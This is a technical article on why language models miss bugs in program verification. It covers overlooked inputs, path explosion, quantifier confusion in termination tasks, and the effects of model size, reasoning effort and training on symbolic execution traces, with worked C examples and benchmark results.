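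Bayer and colleagues ran this task eight times on Qwen3-8B, four times with thinking mode on and four times with it off. The model answered "OKAY" every time. In the published excerpt, it reasons that the array is on the stack, so "the pointers here are valid", and that the program never uses released memory. It doesn't ask how large `i` can become. (After training on symbolic execution traces, the same model caught the bug in all four runs.)

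Devstral 2 also mentioned the stack when it excused the 41-byte write, but only after working out that the write was too long. Qwen3-8B instead treated the stack as proof that no access could go wrong. An array on the stack exists for as long as its function runs, but `A[i]` can still fall outside it.

Almost every possible array triggers this bug. If each element is equally likely to be any 32-bit integer, only about one array in 4.2 million contains a zero, and all the others make the program read `A[1024]`. An array without a zero seems like an edge case only because people who write a search usually imagine it succeeding. A model that likewise considers only successful searches will examine only the safe runs and miss the bug.

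Models can also overlook a case in one answer that they identify in another. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* describes a function that returns `x[index]` if `index` is less than `len`, the size of the buffer, and otherwise returns 0. In one answer, the paper's code-reading agent wrote that this check prevents out-of-bounds access. It overlooked an index of −1, which passes the check and reads memory before the buffer. In another answer about the same function, it listed negative indices as a danger.

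The better answer also contained a mistake, the claim that a negative `len` would let a non-negative index pass the check. No non-negative number is less than a negative one.

### Why one typical run covers so little

Each `if` statement gives a program two ways to continue, so a program with *n* independent `if` statements has up to 2^*n* paths. Ten give 1,024 paths, and 30 give about a billion. The number is lower when the conditions depend on each other. A test for `x > 0` followed by a test for `x > 5` allows three paths instead of four, because `x` can't be above 5 without being above 0.

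Symbolic execution has to deal with this growth directly. *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) explains that the technique splits its description of the program's state in two at each `if`, one where the condition is true and one where it is false, and follows both. It treats each possible number of passes through a loop as a separate path, so it may never finish analysing a loop without a fixed limit. The paper's method divides the program into paths or groups of paths and asks a language model about each one separately.

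The chance that a randomly chosen path exposes a bug depends on how many branches the bug involves. If the bug appears only when *k* of the *n* branches go a particular way, then 2^(*n*−*k*) of the 2^*n* paths expose it, so a random path has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of doing so. A bug that needs three particular outcomes appears on one path in eight, whether the program has 5 branches or 50.

However, Bayer and colleagues found that models typically follow a normal run, in which nothing fails. A model that always assumes that the file opens and the search succeeds can't find a bug that appears only when one of them fails, even if the bug depends on a single branch.

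The share of paths that trigger a bug can also differ from the share of inputs that trigger it. In the array search, the second loop can stop at any of 1,024 positions or run off the end, which makes 1,025 paths up to that point. Only one of them reads `A[1024]`, but nearly every input follows that path. A model that traces a small example with a zero in third place checks a different path, which almost no inputs follow.

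An analyst can cover every path without listing them all. Suppose a program has ten optional steps, each of which adds one entry to an array with room for nine. Only the path that takes all ten steps overflows the array, so someone reading the 1,024 paths one by one could take a long time to reach it. It is much faster to work out the most entries the program could add, which is ten. Asking how large `i` can be when the loop reads `A[i]` would expose the bug in the array search just as quickly.

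### Long functions and incomplete lists

A model may leave some paths unchecked even when it has been told what to look for. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, a system that uses a language model to turn the repair of one Linux kernel bug into a general rule, then looks for other code that breaks the rule. A typical rule is that after a certain function succeeds, any later error-handling path must release what the function acquired.

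The researchers tested BugStone on 770 faulty functions and their repaired versions. With Llama-4 as the language model, its recall was 85.8%, so it missed about 109 of the faulty functions. After examining the misses by hand, they identified four causes:

- Incomplete analysis: the model did not work through every case, especially in long code. When a function had several error-handling paths or several relevant calls, the model often left some out, even though the prompt told it to go line by line.
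- Complex conditions: if a program allocates something only under a certain condition, it must also release it under that condition. The model often failed to connect the two.
- Invented behaviour: the model wrongly assumed that a function behaved in a certain way and concluded that the rule did not apply.
- Missing context: the model needed information from outside the function it was reading.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to incomplete analysis but give no count for each cause. The rule had already told the model which calls mattered, so ignorance of the type of bug can't explain these misses. They also note that a model may return an incomplete list when asked to name all the functions or variables in a file. That task requires almost no reasoning about what the code does.

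Their results for different types of rule only partly fit this explanation. Recall was 83.0% for rules about cleaning up on error-handling paths after a call succeeds, and 91.5% for rules about lowering a reference count (a tally of how many parts of a program are using an object). Both types of rule apply to every error-handling path, so the number of paths to check can't be the only source of difficulty.

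*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of industrial software, also reports that models often overlooked boundary conditions in code with many loops, deeply nested branches or complex logical expressions.

A bug's position in the program may matter too. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, inserted simple faults into Python and Java programs and asked ten models, most of them now old, to identify the faulty line. Of the faults the models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. The models may have given less attention to later code. They may also have found some later faults but given the wrong line number, which counted as a miss, because line numbers may be harder to work out further down a long program.

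Haroon and colleagues then made changes that did not affect the programs' behaviour, such as adding misleading comments or code that never runs. In 78% of cases, a model failed to locate a fault it had found before. Some of these failures may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because the researchers retested only faults that the model had already found once. Still, code that never runs caused more failures than misleading variable names, which suggests that irrelevant code can distract a model from the relevant lines.

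### A function that carries on after its inner call

Models can miss a bug even when there is no input to choose. The program below takes no input and has only one run, but Ministral 3 8B got it wrong. The property to check is that no run calls `reach_error`.

```c
extern void reach_error(void);
void f(int n) {
    if (n < 3) return;
    n--;
    f(n);
    ERROR: reach_error();
}
int main(void) {
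    f(4);
}
```

The run goes like this:

1. `f(4)` lowers its `n` to 3 and calls `f(3)`.
2. `f(3)` lowers its `n` to 2 and calls `f(2)`.
3. `f(2)` returns immediately, because 2 is less than 3.
4. `f(3)` continues with the line after its call, which is the error label, and calls `reach_error`.

Ministral 3 8B correctly stated that the recursion stops when `n` falls below 3, but then claimed that execution never reaches the label. It seems to have mistaken the end of the innermost call for the end of the whole chain, although the `return` in `f(2)` ends only `f(2)`. The label may have contributed to this mistake, because programmers often place an error label after a `return` and jump to it with `goto`. But a label in C doesn't stop execution from running into it.

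### A loop that undoes its own progress

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a different mistake in the termination task with two integers, arguing that `i` keeps falling and must eventually reach 0. The loop is equivalent to this one:

```c
while (i > 0 && j > 0) {
    if (i == j) {
        i--;
    } else if (i > j) {
        j = i;
    } else {
        int t = i;
        i = j;
        j = t;
    }
}
```

Starting from (4, 5), the loop swaps the values to get (5, 4), copies the larger one to get (5, 5), and then lowers `i`, which gives (4, 5) again. Sonnet 4.5 was right that the loop regularly lowers `i`, but it overlooked that the swap raises `i` again. Showing that a variable sometimes falls doesn't prove that a loop ends, because later steps may raise it again.

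In fact, the larger of the two numbers never changes. Swapping the numbers preserves it, as does copying the larger over the smaller. When the two are equal, the loop lowers only `i`, so `j` keeps the old value. If the larger number is 5, the loop soon alternates between 4 and 5, and neither variable can reach 0.

The same argument covers every starting pair. The loop ends immediately if either number is zero or negative, and after one pass if both are 1. From any other pair it runs forever, so about a quarter of all possible inputs violate the property. Sonnet 4.5 could have found the bug by following almost any pair of small positive numbers for a few passes. Seven of the 14 models got this task wrong, while DeepSeek R1 answered correctly and gave 4 and 5 as its example.

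A worked example would have helped here, but in the array search a convenient example hides the bug. A model therefore needs to try specific values and choose the ones most likely to make the code fail.

Mistakes about where execution goes can also cause false alarms. In one case from the project-scale tests by Li and colleagues, a model matched two consecutive calls to the same function to different versions of it, one for the Haiku operating system and one for Windows, a combination that no real build contains.

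### How reliably can models simulate a program?

Giving a model the input separates the two problems, since the model then only has to work out what the program does. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 427 short Python snippets. Each snippet came with five regular inputs, five edge inputs (such as empty strings or very large values) and two invalid inputs that the model had to recognise as invalid.

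Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the snippets and the type of input. Based on the counts of wrong answers, the error rate was 5.9% on regular inputs and 10.8% on edge inputs. Edge cases are therefore harder to work through, as well as easy to overlook. But the models still got about nine in ten edge cases right when they were given the input, so on short programs the larger obstacle may be thinking of the right input.

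The researchers sorted the reasoning errors into nine categories. The table adds up their counts for regular and edge inputs across the four models.

| Category | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 | 670 (48%) |
| Indexing | Claude read an empty range as the numbers from −11 to −1 | 127 (9%) |
| Misreporting the final output | Gemini worked out "aaayyyaba" but reported "aaayyyaab" | 116 (8%) |
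| Skipping statements | Gemini left out updates inside a loop | 113 (8%) |
| Lack of fact verification or logic following | Claude did not check whether 2,639 was prime (it is 7 × 13 × 29) | 99 (7%) |
| Misreading the input | A model mistakes the length of a string | 97 (7%) |
| Control flow | Gemini judged two characters equal when they were not | 89 (6%) |
| Misjudging a built-in function | Claude could not work out an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint | 55 (4%) |
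| Hallucination | Claude made up large numbers instead of calculating them | 34 (2%) |

Computation errors probably matter less for finding defects than this table suggests. In the C benchmark, the judge attributed 27% of missed overflow bugs to incorrect reasoning, but only 3% of missed memory-safety bugs. Detecting an overflow often depends on exact values, whereas seeing that the array search can read `A[1024]` takes no difficult arithmetic.

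Newer models still make more mistakes on longer runs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning predicted the final output of Python and C++ programs correctly in 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer ones. The longer runs also differed in their values and in the branches they took, so length alone may not explain the drop. When asked for the values of several variables partway through a loop, the model was right 65.5% of the time. Checking a property often requires knowing such values, for example the value of `i` when the program reads `A[i]`.

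Neither study found that models consistently made more mistakes on programs with more branches. In the tests by Abdollahi and colleagues, the programs that models got wrong had fewer branches on average. This is consistent with the path counts above, because a program follows a single path once its input is fixed. Extra branches make it harder to find the input that triggers a bug, but they don't necessarily make it harder to trace what the program does with that input.

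Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether a tool could correct computation errors. For each of 439 errors, they wrote the calculation that the model had got wrong as a line of Python and ran it. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its earlier reasoning, and asked it to continue. This corrected 258 of the errors, which they report as 58%.

A fully automatic tool might do worse, because people had located each mistake and written the right calculation. The researchers also report no comparison in which the models tried again without the tool, so some of the 258 corrections may not be due to it. In some of the remaining cases, the model failed to use the correct result or made a new mistake after receiving it. In others, it had also misunderstood a loop or a branch, so correcting the calculation was not enough.

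## What goes wrong with "for every run" and "for some run"?

A model can trace a program correctly and still give the wrong verdict because it confuses "every" with "some". Most of the known cases concern termination, where three statements are easy to mix up:

- Every run ends: the program satisfies the termination property.
- Some run never ends: the program violates the property.
- Some run ends: the program can terminate.

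"Some run ends" can be true whether the property holds or is violated, so it doesn't settle the question.

### A loop that can stop but doesn't have to

One termination task in the benchmark by Bayer and colleagues reads a new arbitrary value, 0 or 1, before each pass through its loop. The version below leaves out two assertions that never fail, which check that `x` stays between 0 and 40.

```c
extern _Bool __VERIFIER_nondet_bool(void);
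int main(void) {
    int x = 0;
    while (__VERIFIER_nondet_bool() == 0) {
        if (__VERIFIER_nondet_bool() == 0) {
            x++;
            if (x > 40) x = 0;
        }
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The loop ends as soon as its condition reads a 1. Mistral Large 3 answered that the program terminates because the function "can return 1 (terminating the loop) at any point". That is true, but it proves only that some run ends. Here is a run that doesn't:

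1. `x` is 0 and the loop condition reads 0, so the loop continues.
2. The `if` reads 1, so `x` stays at 0.
3. Execution returns to the loop condition with `x` still at 0, so the program is in the same state as at the start, and the same two values can follow again.

The program doesn't limit how often these steps repeat, so one possible run repeats them forever. Several other models made the same mistake.

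### A nondeterministic input is not a coin

The wrong answer is tempting because an endless run seems unlikely. If each value came from the toss of a fair coin, the chance that the loop condition gets 0 at least *n* times in a row would be (1/2)^*n*. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten passes and about one in a billion for thirty. The loop would make one pass on average, and because (1/2)^*n* tends to 0 as *n* grows, the chance that it runs forever would be 0.

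But a nondeterministic input has no probabilities attached. The prompt's instructions were to assume that the function returns "an arbitrary value", which doesn't guarantee that it will ever return 1. In real software, the boolean might indicate whether a device is ready, and a broken device could return 0 every time.

Even with a coin, the program would have only the weaker property of ending with probability 1. It would not end on every run, because an endless series of zeros would still be possible.

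An engineer may have good reason to add a fairness assumption, for example that the device can't stay unready forever. The loop would then terminate, but that assumption isn't part of the benchmark. The published excerpt from Mistral Large 3's answer goes from "can end" to "will end" without mentioning fairness or probability.

### Why termination?

Termination accounts for 66 of the 84 misses that the judge in the C benchmark attributed to quantifier confusion. A likely reason is that termination requires a good event, the program reaching its end, while the other four properties forbid a bad one, such as a call to the error function. To find a violation of those four, a model can check whether the bad event can happen, because one run where it does is enough. A model that checks termination the same way will find the loop's exit and answer "yes", even though other runs may never end.

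The prompt's wording may also contribute. It defines termination to mean that "every execution path finally reaches the end of the program", but its closing instruction asks for "OKAY" if "the program terminates". English sentences like this often describe what normally happens. "Adults have driving licences" can pass as true even though some adults have none, and "the program terminates" can likewise mean that it usually does.

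*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models distinguish such generalisations from statements about "all adults". Only a statement with "all" makes a conclusion about a particular adult certain. Accuracy on the questions with "all" ranged from 7% to 75%, so the models of the time made mistakes even when "all" was explicit.

### False alarms on termination

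If a model always treated one finished run as enough, its mistakes would all be misses:

| Program | Correct verdict | Verdict if one finished run were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counts down from 10 to 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Repeats until an arbitrary boolean is 1 | Violated | Holds |
| Repeats `while (1)` with no exit | Violated | Violated |

Mistral Large 3's results fit this pattern. The model was right about every terminating program in all four runs of the benchmark, but caught only 47.5% of the termination violations. It also made other kinds of mistake, such as faulty arithmetic on the countdown in twos, so quantifier confusion can't explain all of its misses.

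GPT-OSS 120B had the opposite results. It caught every termination violation but rejected almost a quarter of the terminating programs, and it accepted only 58.3% of those with more than 100 lines. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B caught 97.5% of the violations and accepted 81.0% of the terminating programs. Together, the two models gave almost two-thirds of all the wrong answers on terminating programs. The judge attributed most of the false alarms on termination to a misunderstood specification.

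This suggests that the GPT-OSS models also answered a different question from the one in the prompt, but it doesn't prove that they made the same error as Mistral Large 3. Mistaking "some run ends" for "every run ends" can't cause a false alarm, because both statements are true of a program that always terminates.

A model might instead fail to prove that every run ends and treat this failure as proof that some run doesn't. It might also take the phrase "reaches the end of the program" too literally and reject a program that stops early by calling `abort`. Bayer and colleagues give no example of a false alarm on termination, so these explanations are guesses.

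### Five models on 2,328 programs

Sultan and colleagues used a prompt that states both quantifiers, with a program described as one that "may either terminate for all inputs or diverge for some inputs", where "diverge" means run forever. One of the prompt's two worked examples is a program that runs forever only if its input is even. They tested five models, including CWM, a research model for code from Meta, on 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. Thinking mode was on for all except GPT-4o, which doesn't have one.

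| Model | F1 on non-terminating programs | Valid witnesses among correct "does not terminate" verdicts | Score with one answer | Score with unanimous voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 41.4% | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 40.7% | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 0.80 | 30.6% | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 24.8% | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 27.3% | −5,145 | 546 |

The detailed results imply that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each caught about 98% of the non-terminating programs. In the benchmark by Bayer and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 caught only 85.0%. Clearer wording may have helped, but the tests also used different programs, and Sonnet 4.5 had thinking mode on only in the larger one. Its prompt also included a warning that wrongly answering "terminates" was the most severe error.

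The models were much worse at producing witnesses. For each "does not terminate" verdict, a model had to supply a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that a run could follow forever. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow that cycle. For more than half of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts, GPT-5 gave no witness that the tool could confirm.

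A model can identify the right loop and still get a detail of the graph wrong, so a rejected witness doesn't show that it guessed. GPT-5's graphs always had the right format. The competition accepts a witness if any of several tools confirms it, whereas Sultan and colleagues used only one, so 41.4% is a conservative figure. Program length also seems to matter, since the programs with valid witnesses from GPT-5 averaged 4,874 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while those with rejected witnesses averaged 10,356.

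### What unanimous voting can and cannot fix

The last column of the table shows the effect of voting. Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers for each program, drew 10 of them at random, and accepted a verdict only if all the drawn answers that gave a verdict agreed. They counted any disagreement as "unknown", which avoids the heavy penalty for a wrong verdict.

Voting helped the less consistent models most. Qwen3-32B disagreed with itself on 23% of the programs, and its score rose from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 disagreed with itself on only 3%, and its score rose by about 300 points. That put it between the two best tools in the 2025 competition, PROTON with 3,685 points and UAutomizer with 3,334. (The maximum was 4,079. It is higher than the 3,855 points available from simply adding up the tasks because the score gives equal weight to four categories of program.)

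The higher scores come from replacing doubtful verdicts with "unknown", not from solving more programs. F1 counts "unknown" as an error, and Qwen3-32B's F1 on non-terminating programs fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

Voting also removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a model's answers are independent and it gets a certain program wrong half the time. Ten answers will all be wrong in about 0.1% of votes. If it gets the program wrong 95% of the time, they will all be wrong in about 60% of votes. A model that consistently takes "can end" to mean "must end" will therefore often give a unanimous wrong verdict.

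### Which inputs make a program run forever?

A bare verdict doesn't reveal which runs a model considered. Sultan and colleagues therefore also asked models for a divergence precondition, the condition on a program's inputs under which it runs forever. One of their programs contains this loop:

```c
int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

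We can find the precondition by dividing the possible starting values into four groups:

1. If `i` is 0 or more, the loop never starts and the program ends.
2. If `i` is between −4 and −1, it rises by 1 on each pass until it reaches 0, and the program ends.
3. If `i` is −5, the loop leaves it unchanged. It stays below 0, so the program runs forever.
4. If `i` is below −5, it rises by 1 on each pass. It can't skip −5, so it gets stuck there and the program runs forever.

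The divergence precondition is therefore `i <= -5`. For a 32-bit integer, that covers 2,147,483,644 starting values, just under half of them.

Let *D* be the set of inputs on which the program runs forever. A condition is sound if every input that satisfies it belongs to *D*, and complete if every input in *D* satisfies it. Sultan and colleagues accepted only conditions that were both sound and complete.

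| Proposed condition | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| `i == -5` | Yes | No: it leaves out −6, for example |
| `i < 0` | No: it includes −1, for example | Yes |
| `i <= -5` | Yes | Yes |

Models confuse the claim that every run ends with the claim that some run ends. Stating *D*, the set of inputs on which the program runs forever, separates the two. Every run ends if *D* is empty, and some run ends if at least one input lies outside *D*. Here *D* contains −5 but not 0, so some runs end but not all.

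This method works only if a fixed list of inputs determines the whole run. It doesn't cover the loop with the arbitrary boolean, which reads new values on every pass and may read infinitely many.

For the test, people worked out the exact conditions for 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs each. One person did all 40, and four others divided the programs among themselves and agreed with every answer. The theorem prover Z3 then checked whether each model's condition was logically equivalent to the correct one, so `x < 10` and `x <= 9` counted as the same answer when `x` is an integer.

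Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition in 87% of its attempts, Qwen3-32B in 85% and CWM in 82%. With three attempts per program, the chance of at least one correct answer rose to between 94% and 96%. On the same programs, 75% to 80% of the models' attempts at a graph witness succeeded, far above their rates on the full set. This suggests that longer or more complex programs cause many of the failed witness attempts.

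Sultan and colleagues then tried 40 programs with non-linear conditions, which involve products or squares of variables. Sonnet 4.5, the only model they tested on these, was right in 76.7% of its attempts. With three attempts, the figure rose to 86.5%. In most of its errors, it left out a check that the program makes before the loop, or gave a condition that was sound but incomplete.

The scoring counts an incomplete condition as wrong. The program that moves `i` from any value between −5 and 5 to 0 and keeps it there runs forever for all eleven starting values. CWM answered `i = 0`, which is one of those values, but this counted as wrong. The results therefore understate how often the models found a real violation.

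They don't show whether the models would have noticed the violations unprompted, because the prompt described each program as one that "does not terminate for all inputs". That phrase can mean that at least one input makes the program run forever, as the researchers intended, or that every input does. Models can get this kind of scope wrong. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports, from a reading of answers to logic problems, that models often misjudged what a quantifier applied to, especially when the problem repeated information.

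### "Every" and "some" outside code

Logicians often treat "must" and "might" as quantifiers over possible situations. "It must be raining" means it is raining in all of them, and "it might be raining" means it is raining in at least one. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested 29 models, all now old, on inferences with these words.

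The models generally recognised that "might not" is equivalent to "not must". The same rule makes "some run never ends" the opposite of "every run ends". But almost all of them also accepted the clearly invalid inference that if something might be in one place and might be in another, it might be in both at once. The same mistake in code would be to conclude that a single run can take both branches of an `if` because one run can take the first and another run can take the second. A model that made this mistake could report a bug on a path that no run can follow.

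Newer models can also fail to apply the meaning of "must" that a question specifies. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested five models on pairs of problems with the same premise and conclusion but different rules about which situations can be reached from which. In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding. The conclusion is that from every situation reachable from this one, a situation where both are on can be reached. If every step can be reversed, the conclusion must be true, because it is always possible to go back to the start. If steps can be combined but not reversed, it may be false.

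The main test had 160 pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the model answered both halves correctly. A model that always gave the same answer for a given rule, without reading the premise or conclusion, would get 50% of the pairs right. When asked to answer only yes or no, with thinking mode off, four of the five models scored between 2.5% and 25.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0%. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1%. The low scores may not carry over to the C benchmark, where models wrote out their steps even with thinking mode off.

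*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that resembles the bias towards "holds". It tested eight models on 2,880 problems, each with a set of general rules and a conclusion to judge as true, false or unknown. The models did better when the conclusion was true than when it was false or unknown. The form of the conclusion may account for some of the difference, because the true conclusions were if–then statements, while the false ones joined several conditions with "and".

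*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) provides the most direct test of wording. It examines logic problems that often state general rules with words such as "some" or "something". Models tended to read these rules as claims about particular things. In one case, a model objected that the text did not state that "every shadowed thing is unplanned", although that was the rule's intended meaning.

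In 161 problems, the researchers changed only the quantifier word, for example from "Something that" to "Everything that". GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 58% to 63%. Both gains are borderline, with uncertainty intervals of 0 to 13 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B and −1 to 11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Problems with clear quantifiers could still be hard when they needed many steps of reasoning. Juran and colleagues also built problems that always used "every", "all" or "no" for general rules. With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 120B solved 89% of those that needed up to three steps but only 10% of those that needed 13 or more.

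Researchers could easily try a similar rewording on the C benchmark by replacing "if the program terminates" with "if every run of the program ends" in the closing instruction, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If Mistral Large 3 then caught many more termination violations, the original wording would be part of the cause. If it still treated a loop that can end as one that always ends, the problem would lie in how the model reasons about runs.

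## Do larger models, longer reasoning or special training help?

Longer reasoning has the best record of reducing missed bugs, at least in models that are already fairly capable. A model's size is a weaker predictor of how many bugs it will miss. Extra training can also help, but some kinds only make a model flag more code, both correct and buggy.

### Size

On the C benchmark, the three Mistral models caught between 41.7% and 50.2% of the violations, although they range in size from 8 billion to 675 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). GPT-OSS 20B caught 84.1% with only 20 billion parameters. Bayer and colleagues conclude that training data and objectives matter more than model size.

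Within other families, the larger models scored higher. GPT-OSS rose from 84.1% at 20 billion parameters to 90.8% at 120 billion, Qwen3 from 49.4% at 8 billion to 56.9% at 32 billion, and Qwen3-Coder from 38.7% at 30 billion to 74.8% at 480 billion. Models from one family probably share much of their training, so these comparisons isolate the effect of size better than comparing GPT-OSS with Mistral does.

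*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) found no consistent effect of size in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to judge both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a piece of code, using retrieved knowledge about vulnerabilities. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B each got 25% of the pairs right, and Qwen3-14B got 22%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length got 29%, the same as the best 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

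### Thinking mode and lost answers

Bayer and colleagues turned thinking mode on for two Qwen models. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Thinking mode | Property holds | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 90.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 85.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 95.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 95.2 | 77.8 |

The share of violations the larger model caught rose by 21 percentage points, and it did no worse on sound programs, so it became better at telling the two apart. It improved on all five properties, most of all on memory safety, from 39.0% to 69.0%. The smaller model gained 4 to 7 points on memory safety, overflow and termination, but lost 11 on reachability and 12.5 on data races.

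The output limit may explain some of the smaller model's poor result. In these tests, an answer could have at most 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning. A model that was still reasoning when it reached the limit never gave a verdict, and its answer counted as wrong. In thinking mode, between 9% and 45% of answers had no usable verdict, depending on the model and its training.

An answer lost to the output limit on a violating program therefore lowers the score as much as a miss, even though the model never approved the program. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B judged 85.4% of the sound programs correctly, so it lost at most 14.6% of its answers on them. If it also lost 14.6% of its answers on violating programs, it caught about 56% of the violations on which it reached a verdict. The figure with thinking mode off is 50.8%. Thinking may have helped the small model a little, and the output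 limit may have hidden the benefit.

### More effort in newer models

Many newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. AI agents had written the patches. All 90 passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but 55 were wrong when judged by stricter tests and a check of the labels. The models could read the project and run their own tests.

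| Model | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Higher effort reduced misses for all three models, with few extra false alarms, although the difference for Sonnet is borderline. Haiku, a smaller and much cheaper model, accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than Opus did at low effort. In most rejections of wrong patches, the model named the defect that the stricter tests check. Higher effort added rejections of this kind, so the models were not just becoming more likely to reject any patch.

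At low effort, Opus skipped thinking in 18 reviews. It accepted the patch in all 18, and 6 of those patches were wrong. This fits the idea that a model approves code when it hasn't found a problem with it.

Even at high effort, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because a model that compared the tests with the original bug reports judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the report did not require what the failing test checks. Opus still accepted fewer of the other 23 patches at high effort than at low effort, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

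The benefit can also level off. Shen and colleagues calculate that moving Opus from low to medium effort cost 41 cents for each additional wrong patch it caught, while moving from medium to high cost $2.30.

The results for C and C++ vulnerabilities are similar. In *SBVUL*'s tests, raising Opus 5.5 from medium to very high effort increased the share of vulnerable functions it flagged from 89% to 94%, and the share in which it correctly explained a vulnerable statement from 66% to 73%. The higher effort also increased the share of repaired functions it flagged from 52% to 54%, and cost 3.5 times as much.

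Qwen 3.8 gained nothing from thinking when it searched for suspicious statements. With thinking, it found a vulnerable statement in 55% of the functions, compared with 56% without. The researchers capped its thinking at 4,096 tokens, and some calls still timed out, so the token or time limit may have hidden a benefit here too.

*SWE-Test* (2026) is more directly relevant to overlooked inputs, because models must predict an input that triggers a vulnerability. With feedback on its attempts, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 15 of 60 trials at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4, 2 and 11 trials at the same effort levels. High effort helped in both settings, but the counts without feedback are small.

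### Turning a C program into training text

Bayer and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-8B what programs do, using the records that a symbolic execution engine produces. Their engine, Soteria, comes from Ayoun, Sjöstedt and Raad (2025), in *Soteria*. It works directly on the source language, where many such tools first translate the program into a simpler one. One of the programs in the training data, slightly shortened, amounts to this:

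```c
int main(void) {
    int x;
    if (x == 10) {
        return 1;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The variable `x` never receives a value before the program reads it. Soteria's trace, the log of its analysis, proceeds as follows:

1. At the declaration, Soteria adds `x` to its store, a table of the variables, and marks it `Uninit`.
2. To evaluate `x == 10`, it has to read `x`. It finds the mark and switches to an error state.
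3. It records the error, an access to uninitialised memory, with the exact place in the file. It also records the conditions under which a run gets there, and in this case the list of conditions is empty.
4. It ends with the words "Bug is manifest!!".

A manifest bug is one that Soteria has proved to occur on all feasible inputs. If Soteria finds an error path for some inputs but can't prove that all inputs lead to an error, the bug is latent. The write to `a[10]` in the ten-element array would be latent, because only the input 10 causes it.

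The source code came from CodeParrot, a collection with more than 14 million C files from GitHub. About a million of them were self-contained, and Soteria produced usable traces for 34,495. Bayer and colleagues kept the 3,208 traces with manifest bugs and used them for continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text, as it did in its original training. The traces contained no questions about the benchmark's properties, and the training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

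### Training and thinking together

The table gives the share of violations that Qwen3-8B caught in each of the four combinations.

| | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.4% | 48.0% | −1.4 points |
| Trained on bug traces | 56.7% | 67.3% | +10.6 points |
| Effect of training | +7.3 points | +19.3 points | |

If the effects of training and thinking mode simply added up, the trained model with thinking on would catch 49.4 + 7.3 − 1.4 = 55.3% of the violations. It caught 67.3%, 12 points more. This difference is an interaction effect, because training added 19.3 points with thinking on but 7.3 with it off.

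The 12-point difference is well beyond the variation between repeated tests, which was about one or two points. Lost answers can't explain it either, because among answers with a verdict, the trained model caught 77.1% of the violations, while the untrained model with thinking mode on caught about 56%, by the estimate above.

Accuracy on sound programs fell from 90.7% for the untrained model with thinking mode off to 78.0% for the trained model with thinking mode on. It fell because the trained model reached no verdict on 14.1% of the sound programs. Among those it did judge, it was correct on 90.8%, compared with 91.2% for the untrained model. It raised false alarms on about 8% of all the sound programs, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 9%.

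This comparison may make the trained model look somewhat better than it is, because the programs on which it reached the output limit were probably harder than the rest. Raising the limit to 24,576 tokens improved overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and between 10% and 14% of answers still timed out.

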